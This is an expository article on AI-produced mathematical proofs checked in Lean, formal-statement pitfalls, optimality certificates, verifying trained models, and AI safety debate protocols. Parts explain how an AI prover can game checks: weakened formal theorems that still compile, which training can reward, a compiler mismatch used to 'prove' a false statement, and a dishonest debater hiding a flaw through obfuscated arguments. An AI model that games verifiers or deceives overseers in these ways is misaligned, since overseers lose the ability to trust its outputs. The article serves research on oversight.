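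Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and that the company checked it in Lean the next day. The proof's algorithm counts a formula's solutions, rather than only deciding whether one exists, for formulas whose brackets have a fixed maximum size. Counting also makes the honest prover in the sum-check protocol slow, but neither OpenAI's algorithm nor Anthropic's is likely to speed one up soon. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for formulas with more than 10^10000 variables. No computer could store a formula that large.

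Both companies published a proof in prose and a version in Lean. Root.cz notes that OpenAI's Lean theorem gives a somewhat weaker time bound than its paper. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but anyone who wants to use the paper's exact bound has to rely on the prose argument, which Lean's kernel has not checked.

Impagliazzo and Paturi, both at the University of California, San Diego, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. They said their involvement should not count as certification and asked OpenAI for all its raw data. The company agreed to publish the data and fund a conference. The reviewers are unpaid volunteers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*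 calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts will have to turn into understanding.

Some readers accepted the result before it had been reviewed. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) treated the matter as settled the day after the announcement, and by late November Siggy's *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026) was outlining the argument for blog readers. But Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still describes the refutations as claims, even though it appeared after the companies had also published their proofs of Valiant's conjecture. The Lean check makes a gap in the logic very unlikely, but the reviewers still have to judge whether the formal statement is right and work out why the algorithm works.

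Impagliazzo was less cheerful than his colleagues when AFP interviewed the three for an article in The Standard. He would have much preferred the refutation to be "discovered by a human who could explain their thought process". He said that people who solve a problem also share how they got there, which is often more valuable than the solution.

### Navier–Stokes and 722 manuscripts

OpenAI had made two major announcements before this. On 8 September it said that an internal model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in finite time. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to The Next Web. The result concerns a fluid under an external force, a case that the official statement of the Millennium Prize problem allows.

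OpenAI presented the result to reporters before publishing the proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on a related problem with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning which method they were using. OpenAI denied this, as Scientific American reported. A Lean check can show that a proof is valid, but it can't settle a dispute over where the ideas came from.

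Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that there now seems to be little doubt that the solution is correct, although the prose proof is "mostly incomprehensible". Nearly all of that confidence comes from the formal version. By contrast, mathematicians accepted Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem long before Anthropic formalised it.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, and people have found several problems with them since.

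- OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error. None of them came with Lean code.
- Of the 290 theorems that did come with Lean code, about 38 have code that never states the paper's main theorem, by Buzzard's count. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.
- One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. Its headline Lean theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.
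- Avigad and his co-authors found that many of the prose and Lean versions differ in subtle or significant ways.

Buzzard saw no reason to expect the remaining results to fail a proper check, but in November nobody had yet done that check for many of them.

### What a passed check leaves open

A file can compile without errors and still prove the wrong thing. Buzzard gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

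A slip that makes the formal statement false would do little harm, because no valid proof of it exists. A slip that makes a theorem too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. If someone typed n < 0 in place of n ≥ 3, no natural number would meet the condition, and a one-line proof would pass. Training that rewards a model for every file the kernel accepts also rewards slips that weaken the theorem.

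The risk grows with the number of definitions behind a statement. The company Axiom Math has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that Babai and Moran trusted less than a randomised primality test. The formal statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, including those of the exceptional groups called sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. That is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, but the proof would still pass the check if the definition of a simple group were accidentally too narrow or the list of known groups too broad. Either mistake would make the theorem weaker than it should be.

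A similar case is OpenAI's claim to have constructed quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of physicists examined the material and released it on 25 November. Their paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as a test was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the construction is Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They say a computer can settle whether the proof is valid, so the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". Critics still dispute the answer. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* rejects claims that the work solves half of the prize problem, and finds nothing in the related material that resembles the Standard Model of particle physics.

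Stating the exponential time hypothesis formally also requires care, because the statement has to define what an algorithm is and what counts as one step. If the definition let a single step do an enormous amount of work, the hypothesis would be easy to refute.

The kernel can also be wrong. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, published an account in August 2026 of a bug that had made it unsound. A month later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a fault outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text. If the starting position was impossibly far along, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. The firm used this mismatch to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean marked the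 proof as correct, but its list of the proof's assumptions included an extra axiom, in effect that the compiler is right, which a reader who checked the list would have noticed.

People can rule out much of this when they try, as they did with the Riemann proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes the checks they completed within about a day.

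1. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. They worked on a plain data file, so malicious code in the original could not interfere with them.

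Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that, assuming set theory, they can't accept a false result. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The first of these checks matters most when the prover is untrusted. Other people wrote the Riemann statement before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adapt it to what they could prove. OpenAI supplied its own test for Yang–Mills, and the test was too weak. Few new theorems will already have a vetted statement in a library. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, currently needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

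### Building on proofs that nobody has digested

One view is that a checked proof is enough to build on, because to use a theorem, a mathematician needs to know that it is true and exactly what it says. People already work this way. The elliptic-curve preprints described earlier start from the claimed refutations of the exponential time hypothesis. Henry Yuen had spent years on a question about how quickly the chance of cheating falls when entangled provers face many copies of the same questions at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that OpenAI's answer is correct, partly because it reportedly has a Lean version, and says he will need time to digest it. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Axiom has formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, and wants AI agents to use it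 as a foundation.

Avigad and his colleagues doubt that such files are worth much. The company Math, Inc. produced a formal proof of a result on packing spheres in eight dimensions, which a team of mathematicians was already formalising. The team found that cleaning up the AI-generated code was more trouble than starting again, and threw the code away. Avigad's group thinks Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat will probably have little lasting value either. They want formal proofs that people can adapt, generalise and connect with other fields, and they fear that a race to formalise everything could set mathematics back by decades.

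The two sides partly have different uses in mind. Someone who only needs the Riemann Hypothesis as a premise can take it from Alpöge's file today, but someone who wants to prove a related conjecture needs to understand the method, which the file contains but doesn't explain. Alpöge himself says he is presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

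Research can continue while people catch up. Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified a theorem of Peter Scholze's without fully understanding the proof, according to a presentation by Lean (2026), and Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle". Within two days of the Riemann announcement, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft explaining its methods. AI systems may also extend one another's results without people explaining them first. Impagliazzo expects AI systems to do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

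The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a Millennium Prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have since passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. On 22 November, a day after the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved.

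## Certifying that an answer is the best available, or how good it is

Many requests to an AI system ask for the best way to do something, such as the shortest delivery route or the most accurate medical test. A system that recommends a route as the shortest is claiming both that the route has a certain length, say 400 km, and that no other route is shorter. The first claim is in NP, and the route itself is the witness. The second is in coNP and may have no short witness, since it covers every alternative route and the verifier can't check them all.

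### When a few numbers rule out everything better

For some problems a short certificate does cover all the alternatives. Suppose a bakery earns €300 on each batch of bread and €200 on each batch of cake. Let x and y be the numbers of batches it bakes in a day, which need not be whole. The bakery wants to maximise its profit in hundreds of euros, 3x + 2y, within three limits:

- x + y ≤ 4, because each batch takes an hour in the oven and the oven is free for four hours.
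- x + 3y ≤ 6, because a batch of bread takes one hour of labour, a batch of cake takes three, and the staff have six.
- x ≤ 3, because customers buy at most three batches of bread.

This is a linear programme, a problem whose objective and limits contain no products or powers of the variables. A prover recommends x = 3 and y = 1, which respects all three limits and earns 11. To show that nothing earns more, it sends the multipliers 2, 0 and 1, one for each limit. The verifier multiplies each limit by its number and adds up the results:

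2(x + y) + 0(x + 3y) + 1x ≤ 2 · 4 + 0 · 6 + 1 · 3.

The left side is 3x + 2y and the right side is 11, so no plan within the limits can earn more than €1,100. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this certificate also shows why the bound holds. The limits on oven time and demand for bread are enough to cap the profit at €1,100, without the limit on labour.

In general, let the aim be to maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. Any list u of non-negative multipliers with uA ≥ c gives the bound

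c·x ≤ uAx ≤ u·b.

By the duality theorem of linear programming, whenever a best plan exists, some choice of u makes this bound equal to the plan's value. The best plan therefore has a certificate with one number per limit.

Such certificates protect users from bugs as well as lies. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011) call an algorithm certifying if it returns an easily checked witness with every output. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor can be slightly extended to do this. For 1,071 and 462, it then returns 21 and the equation 7 · 462 − 3 · 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide 21, so no common divisor can exceed 21.

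Some problems have a witness for either answer. Mehlhorn gives the example of colouring a graph with two colours, which amounts to fitting exams into two slots without clashes for any student. The algorithm returns a timetable if one exists, and otherwise returns a ring of an odd number of exams, each sharing a student with the next. The slots would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible when the number is odd.

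In his lecture slides, Mehlhorn motivates certificates with a small linear programme, restricted to whole numbers, that the commercial system Mathematica 4.2 failed to solve. He and Stefan Näher made certificates a design principle of LEDA, a large library of algorithms, in 1995. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues point out in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* that the checker is usually much simpler than the algorithm and is all the user has to trust. Mehlhorn adds that the owner can even keep the algorithm secret and publish only the checker. This approach would suit an AI system whose methods nobody understands, provided the problem has certificates.

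### The shortest tour

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a list of towns. If four towns lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 km wide and 3 km high, going round the edge takes 14 km. Circles of radius 1.5 km around each town show that no tour is shorter. The circles don't overlap, and every tour has to travel from the edge of each circle to the town at its centre and back out, which takes at least 3 km per circle and 12 km in total. A strip 1 km wide separates the two circles on the left from the two on the right. Every tour must cross it at least twice, which adds at least 2 km and brings the total to at least 14 km.

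The radii and the width of the strip are multipliers in a linear programme. For some maps, however, no choice of circles and strips gives a lower bound equal to the length of the shortest tour, and no known kind of short certificate always does. If one existed, NP and coNP would be equal.

As with the impossible timetable, the sum-check protocol can show that no shorter tour exists by proving that the number of such tours is 0. With one variable for each pair of a town and a position in the tour, 50 towns give 2,500 variables, far too many for a prover that adds up all the cases.

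A better choice is to apply the layer-by-layer protocol to the best known general method for finding the shortest tour, which Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962. Their method takes about n² · 2^n steps for n towns, and the prover must do at least that much work, even if it found the tour by a shortcut. At 10^18 steps a second, that is about three seconds for 50 towns and about 400 million years for 100. The verifier's work would grow only polynomially with n.

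These figures describe a method that works for every map. Particular maps can be much easier. In 2006 a team that included David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook combined bounds from linear programming with a search through cases to prove that a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest possible.

### Settling for nearly the best

A user may not need the best answer if a certificate shows how far the proposed one could be from it. The four circles alone prove that no tour is shorter than 12 km, so a 14 km tour is at most about 17 per cent longer than the shortest. This percentage is a certified gap. A large gap doesn't show that the answer is bad, because the bound may be weak. Here the 14 km tour was already the shortest, and adding the strip closed the gap by raising the bound to 14 km.

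In 1976 Nicos Christofides published a method that quickly finds a tour at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, provided the direct road between two towns is never longer than a detour. Bounds like those from the circles and strips can always certify that the tour is within this limit.

The PCP theorem shows that for some problems even a rough approximation is hard to find. Each check by Håstad's three-bit verifier is an equation specifying whether the sum of three bits of the text must be odd or even. If the claim is true, some text satisfies at least 1 − ε of these equations, and if it is false, no text satisfies more than 1/2 + ε of them. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 equations, the best text satisfies at least 990 if the claim is true and at most 510 if it is false.

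Filling in the bits at random satisfies half the equations on average. Suppose a fast algorithm always found a text that satisfied at least 60 per cent as many equations as the best one. It would satisfy at least 594 when the claim was true and at most 510 when it was false, so it would settle every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. So fast algorithms probably can't guarantee noticeably more for this problem than random filling achieves on average.

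The same reasoning limits certificates. Suppose a short certificate could always prove an upper bound less than twice the true maximum. Then, for small enough ε, whenever a claim is false, a short certificate would prove that no text satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations. Every false claim would therefore have a short refutation, and NP would equal coNP. An AI system with unlimited computing power might find the best text, but we should not expect there always to be a short certificate that the text is within a factor of two of the best. To be convinced, the verifier would need to interact with the system.

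### How good is a trained model?

Claims about trained models are harder to verify because they concern a population that the verifier can only sample. Suppose a company claims that its model answers 90 per cent of customers' questions correctly, when the true figure is 88. The verifier collects 10,000 questions, and the company runs the model and grades all the answers. The model's score on this sample will almost certainly be below 89 per cent, so the company must falsify at least 100 grades to report 90. If the verifier regrades 300 answers at random, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding a falsified grade.

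Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) analyse protocols of this kind in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*. Let g be the gap between the errors the verifier must tolerate and those it must reject. The verifier draws on the order of 1/g² samples but evaluates only about 1/g samples itself, leaving the rest to the prover. In general, no protocol can improve on the 1/g² figure if the samples come from the real world. If a program generates the test data and the parties can choose its random numbers, the verifier needs to draw only about 1/g samples.

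The two parties may also grade the same answer differently. Couteau and colleagues let them disagree completely on a fraction ρ of cases and by at most γ on the rest, so the average disagreement is at most

κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ.

Their protocol works only if g is larger than 2κ. If the graders give opposite verdicts on 2 per cent of answers and agree on the rest, the protocol can't distinguish scores less than 4 percentage points apart.

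### Is it close to the best model?

An error rate alone doesn't show whether someone could have done better. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, note that a model with 15 per cent error could be excellent or very poor compared with others of its type. Let L(h) be the probability that model h mislabels a random case, and L(H) the lowest error achievable in a class H of models. The prover must convince the verifier that

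L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

A cryptographic proof that the company ran its training program correctly wouldn't establish this, because the company may have used poor data or the program may have got stuck.

The verifier can estimate L(h) with about 1/ε² labelled cases. If it already knows that some model in H is almost perfect, this estimate is enough. Otherwise it also has to learn about L(H), which depends on every model in the class. Finding a near-best model without help takes on the order of d/ε² cases, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models in H can label in every possible way.

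Goldwasser and colleagues found a class of prediction rules for which the prover can supply a certificate of loss, which shows that every rule in the class has at least a certain error. Suppose a hospital predicts that patients will return within a month if their risk score is above some cut-off. The prover claims that 10 per cent of all patients score below 40 and do return, while another 10 per cent score 40 or more and don't. A cut-off of 40 or more is wrong about everyone in the first group, and a cut-off below 40 is wrong about everyone in the second. If the claim is true, every cut-off has an error of at least 10 per cent, so one with an error of 11 per cent is within one percentage point of the best. Like the bakery's multipliers, the two groups give a bound that holds for every alternative at once, and the verifier can check their sizes on a small sample.

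Now suppose each of d departments needs its own cut-off. The prover sends d certificates, and the verifier tests whether the whole table of claimed frequencies fits its sample. For a fixed ε, this takes about √d cases, whereas learning the cut-offs takes about d. With a million departments, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the verifier needs 1,000 cases instead of a million. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the model's error can be up to twice the lowest possible, plus ε.

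The prover can also label cases that the verifier chooses. The verifier includes some cases whose correct labels it already knows, and if the prover can't tell which ones they are, it can't lie often without being caught. A verifier that sees only random cases can therefore check results that a learner would need targeted questions to find.

In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2023) removed the factor of two for a related class, in which a model accepts a number if it falls in any of d intervals. The verifier still needs only about √d samples. They also proved that for every class the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples, so a prover can at best reduce the dependence on d to roughly its square root. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a class for which a prover saves almost nothing, because verifying takes as many samples as learning, up to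 a logarithmic factor.

When a fixed function determines each case's label, the protocol in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) needs only about 1/ε labelled cases for any class. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which comes from the difficulty of telling purely random labels from slightly biased ones. The protocol's honest prover needs unlimited computing power, because it must search the whole class and prove that it did so correctly. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) extends verification to rules made of several separate boxes in many dimensions.

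A buyer may only want a result as good as a particular algorithm would give. Mutreja and Shafer also define verification for this goal, and apply it to portfolio advice. An agent picks n of 2n items and loses if a random draw produces an item it didn't pick. The agent needs about n/ε² past draws to choose nearly the best set on its own, but only about √n/ε² to check an untrusted adviser's choice. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is a million draws to choose and 10,000 to check, again ignoring smaller factors.

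All these protocols convince one verifier about one population. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes how a company can publish a model with a certificate that any user can check against her own data. Many training methods ask k questions about the data, each depending on earlier answers. To keep later answers accurate despite this dependence, the best methods need about √k samples. The certificate lists all k answers, so the user knows every question in advance and can check all the answers on the same set of about log k samples. For a million questions, √k is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of k is about 14. If the user accepts, the result is almost certainly valid for her population, even if the company used data from a different one. She still has to retrace the algorithm, so the certificate doesn't save her computing time.

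### Paying for the truth

Instead of checking an answer, the verifier can try to make honesty the most profitable choice. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) replace the prover that might do anything with one that wants the highest expected payment. Ask it how many assignments satisfy a formula, and let p be the fraction it reports. The verifier picks one assignment at random, sets b to 1 if it satisfies the formula and to 0 if it doesn't, and pays

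2 − 2(b − p)².

This is a version of Brier's scoring rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. If the true fraction is q, the average payment is

2 − 2q(1 − q) − 2(p − q)²,

which is highest when p = q. For the formula in the sum-check example, with four satisfying assignments out of eight, the truth earns €1.50 on average. Reporting five earns about €1.47.

In this rational proof, the prover sends one number and the verifier tests one assignment. Ordinary one-message proofs cannot do as much for every claim in coNP unless complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal. Rational proofs lose this advantage in long conversations, where both they and ordinary interactive proofs can handle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

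In theory, the verifier could learn whether a tour is the shortest by asking how many shorter tours exist. In an even simpler scheme, the verifier asks for a tour and pays more the shorter it is. Azar and Micali show that one-message schemes without random payments cover exactly this kind of optimisation problem. A prover that wants the money and can find the shortest tour will provide that tour. The verifier then has the best answer, but no evidence that it is the best apart from its beliefs about the prover's ability and motives.

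Those beliefs have to be very strong, because with 50 towns and 2,500 variables, a prover that reported no shorter tour when there was exactly one would lose less than 10^(−1,500) euros on average. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility Gap Guarantees* identifies this as a practical barrier, since an honest prover may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one. Any outside interest in the verifier's decision, such as a bribe from a haulage company, would outweigh the difference. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, extend the model to several provers but still assume that they lie only to increase their payment, whereas a soundness bound holds whatever the prover wants.

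### Best by what measure, and among which options?

Suppose the bakery can also sell frozen pizzas, which earn €400 a batch and take an hour in the oven but no labour. Four batches of pizza earn €1,600. The certificate for €1,100 is still correct but covers only plans for bread and cake. The hospital's certificate has the same limit. It shows that no other cut-off on the risk score does much better, but a model that also used blood tests might make half as many errors.

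In every method here, including payment by results, "best" means best by a stated objective among stated options. For routes on a fixed map, the objective and the options are easy to write down. For a medical treatment or an economic policy, nobody has a complete list of the options, and the stated objective may leave out something people care about.

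## Claims that depend on a human judge or a database

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a contract of 3,000 clauses and wants to be sure that every clause is sound. An experienced lawyer can judge each clause, but nobody can write her judgement down as a formula. Reading the whole contract would take her weeks, so the company wants to be convinced after asking her about only a few clauses. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use laws and contracts as their main example, and note that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

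In complexity theory, the lawyer is an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. An oracle computation is an ordinary program that can question an oracle and use the answers. Here the program asks the lawyer about each clause and outputs 1 if she approves them all. A database, a web search or a laboratory test can also serve as an oracle.

A theorem relativises if it stays true when all parties, and the program they are discussing, can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. If the oracle is a lawyer, a protocol with this property would also work with a stricter lawyer or one who answered at random. Shamir's theorem and the PCP theorem do not relativise.

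### A question the lawyer can't answer

The sum-check protocol ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at a random point. In the example with three variables, the point was (5, 7, 3) and the arithmetic was modulo 101. Suppose a contract has eight clauses, numbered 000 to 111 in binary. Let O(x₁, x₂, x₃) be 1 if the lawyer approves the clause with that number and 0 if she rejects it. The prover claims that the eight values add up to 8. The rounds go as before, but at the end the verifier needs O(5, 7, 3), and no clause has that number.

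The verifier could try to define a value there. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable matches the lawyer's verdicts on the eight real clauses. Its value at (5, 7, 3) is a weighted sum of those verdicts, with these weights:

| Clause | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −48 | 72 | 56 | −84 | 60 | −90 | −70 | 105 |

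Each weight is a product of three factors, one for each digit. A digit 1 contributes the random value r for its variable, and a digit 0 contributes 1 − r, so clause 011 gets (1 − 5) × 7 × 3 = −84. None of the weights is 0 modulo 101, so the verifier would need all eight verdicts, which the protocol was meant to avoid. With a formula, the verifier can substitute 5, 7 and 3 directly and doesn't need all the verdicts.

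The protocol works again if the oracle can answer at such points. The operator of a database could do this by computing the weighted sum over all its entries, but a lawyer couldn't do anything similar. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a protocol for the database case in which the verifier asks the oracle only one question. The prover commits to two low-degree polynomials, G for the questions the program asks and F for the answers, and proves that the program gives the claimed output with these answers. The verifier then picks a random point u and checks that F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u). If any answer is wrong, the two values differ at almost every u. The protocol is an argument, so its soundness depends on cryptography, and the operator has to combine the whole database to answer the one question.

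### One verdict can change the result

No cleverer protocol with a single prover would save much of the lawyer's time on this contract. Suppose she would approve all 3,000 clauses, and an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3 while the verifier asks her at most q questions. On average a clause comes up with probability at most q/3,000, so some clause comes up no more often than that. Now change her verdict on that clause alone. The claim is now false, but a lying prover can send exactly the messages that the honest prover would have sent before the change. The verifier can notice the difference only by asking about that clause, so it still accepts with probability at least

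2/3 − q/3,000.

If soundness requires the probability of accepting a false claim to be at most 1/3, then q must be at least 1,000. Neither more rounds nor cryptography helps, because the lying prover needs no more computing power than the honest one.

The same reasoning applies if a short program generates 2^n clauses on demand, in which case the verifier must ask exponentially many questions. In 1988 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which interactive proofs can't handle every problem in coNP. This helps explain why most theorists were so surprised a year later. In 1994 Richard Chang and six co-authors showed that the oracle need not be specially chosen, because relative to a random oracle, interactive proofs can't handle every problem in PSPACE, with probability 1.

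*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) extends the negative result to arguments, which have to withstand only provers with limited computing power. If programs may query a random oracle, no argument lets a verifier check all of them with far less work than running them. The paper contrasts this with other kinds of oracle, for which researchers have built short arguments. Chen and colleagues explain that the difficulty comes from programs whose output depends on every answer being right. An extreme case is a program that reports whether the lawyer would reject an odd number of clauses, because any single wrong answer flips the result.

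The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute has drawn from such results the rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team would welcome an application that broke the rule, because techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful. The rule applies only where people, or something equally hard to formalise, do the checking. Lean's kernel is an ordinary program, so all the theory in the earlier sections can still be used for the proofs it checks. A result that relativises may still be useless in practice, because an oracle that all parties share represents the limits of human judgement but not the limits of what the AI systems can work out.

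### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two provers argue for opposite answers in front of a verifier, and one wins exactly when the other loses. They showed that debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, and this result does relativise.

The proof starts with any program that uses polynomial memory and may query an oracle. Debater A claims that the program outputs 1 after T steps, and debater B denies this.

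1. A states what the program's memory contains halfway through the run.
2. B disputes one of the two halves: either the start doesn't lead to A's midpoint, or A's midpoint doesn't lead to the output 1.
3. They do the same with the disputed half, and continue until a single step is left.
4. The verifier carries out that step, putting a question to the oracle if the program does so there. A wins if the result is what A said it would be, and otherwise B wins.

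If A's claim is true, A can state the correct midpoint every time, so both halves are correct and the last step will be correct whichever halves B disputes. If the claim is false, no midpoint can make both halves correct, so B can always dispute a false one, and the verifier ends up with a false step. The honest debater can therefore always win. A program with limited memory can run for exponentially many steps before it repeats itself, but checking 2^1,000 steps takes only 1,000 rounds. The verifier queries the oracle at most once, with a query that the program itself would make, so the proof works for every oracle. In the other direction, debate can't go beyond PSPACE for the same reason that a single prover can't, and adding an oracle doesn't change this.

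For the contract, the program needs to store only the number of the current clause and whether the lawyer has approved every clause so far. After about 12 rounds of halving, the debaters reach a single clause, and the lawyer reads it.

B knows which half is false, so it doesn't lose track of the error as the verifier did when it followed a random path down through a circuit. Debate also avoids the bound of 1,000 questions, but only by assuming that B is honest and capable. If both debaters prefer the false answer, B can dispute a half that is correct, and the verifier will accept. According to Chen and colleagues, debate assumes that the two models have proper incentives to argue against each other, that they have equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. They note that Irving and his co-authors had already said that the last assumption holds only if lying is harder than refuting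 a lie.

### Pointing to a false step

When the program takes exponentially many steps, an honest A may need exponential time to find the midpoint. A real AI system couldn't run that long, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest debater to run in polynomial time but allow its opponent unlimited computing power. Their simplest protocol has three moves.

1. A writes out all T steps of the computation, including the answers it expects from the oracle.
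2. B names one step that it says is false, together with the few earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks the step, asking the oracle if necessary.

If B objects to clause 1,742, the lawyer reads that clause and her verdict decides the debate. If the computation takes time T, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which is little more. The number of human verdicts stays constant however long the contract is. A may also write the contract and argue for it step by step, provided a person could in principle check the whole argument by reading it.

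The full protocol uses cross-examination, which lets each party question separate copies of a debater, and the copies can't communicate with each other. Babai and his colleagues used a second copy of a program in a similar way to check the program's answers. With a language model, the verifier can do this by deleting the earlier messages from the model's input before asking the next question. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP when the debaters have unlimited computing power. Proofs with two cooperating provers who are kept apart also reach NEXP, but the proof of that result doesn't relativise.

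The verifier asks the lawyer, but the debaters predict what she would say, and the theorem assumes that they can do so accurately. If an honest B predicts her answer wrongly, it may overlook the bad clause or object to a good one. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors acknowledge that this assumption may overestimate AI systems, and they leave open what happens when the human answers are wrong on some questions.

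A second protocol allows for people who disagree by treating the oracle's answer as the opinion of a randomly chosen person. A might state that 75 per cent of lawyers would approve a clause, and if B objects, the verifier polls lawyers to see whether the figure is about right. Small errors in such percentages can add up over a long computation, so the protocol needs a bound K on the program's sensitivity, meaning that changing every answer's probability by at most δ must change the output's probability by less than K · δ. The verifier needs on the order of K² opinions.

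This helps little with the contract. If the chance of approval falls from 100 to 99.99 per cent for every clause, the chance that all 3,000 pass falls to about 74 per cent, so K is in the thousands. K² is in the millions, far more than the 3,000 clauses. Even for a very stable program with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million opinions on a single disputed step. The version that Brown-Cohen and his co-authors checked in Lean has different constants, but "constant" in these theorems means only that the number doesn't grow with T.

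### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The three-move protocol works because A has to write out every step, so an honest B can repeat the computation and find the first place where A's version differs. Many useful arguments are too long to write out in full, which gives a dishonest debater a simple way to win.

Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number n is prime, but n is the product of two 300-digit primes that neither debater knows. B runs a randomised test and learns at once that n is composite. A argues that no number in the lower half of the range from 2 to √n divides n, and that no number in the upper half does either. One of these statements is false, but B can't tell which without finding a factor, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that, so B has to guess. A splits the chosen half again, and after about 1,000 guesses the verifier tests one number. It almost certainly doesn't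 divide n, so A wins.

Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020. A can hide the flaw with almost no computing power and without knowing where it is, but B would need exponential time to refute the argument. In this example, B could still convince the verifier of the truth by showing it the primality test. The problem is serious when B has good reason to think a conclusion is false but no short way to show it. Requiring a full transcript rules out such cases, since A could never write out all the trial divisions, but it also rules out any true claim that has no transcript a person could check.

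Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The prover still divides its claim into smaller ones, but the opponent now acts as an estimator, giving each smaller claim a probability instead of having to name a false one. The prover then challenges one of these estimates, and the debate continues with that claim.

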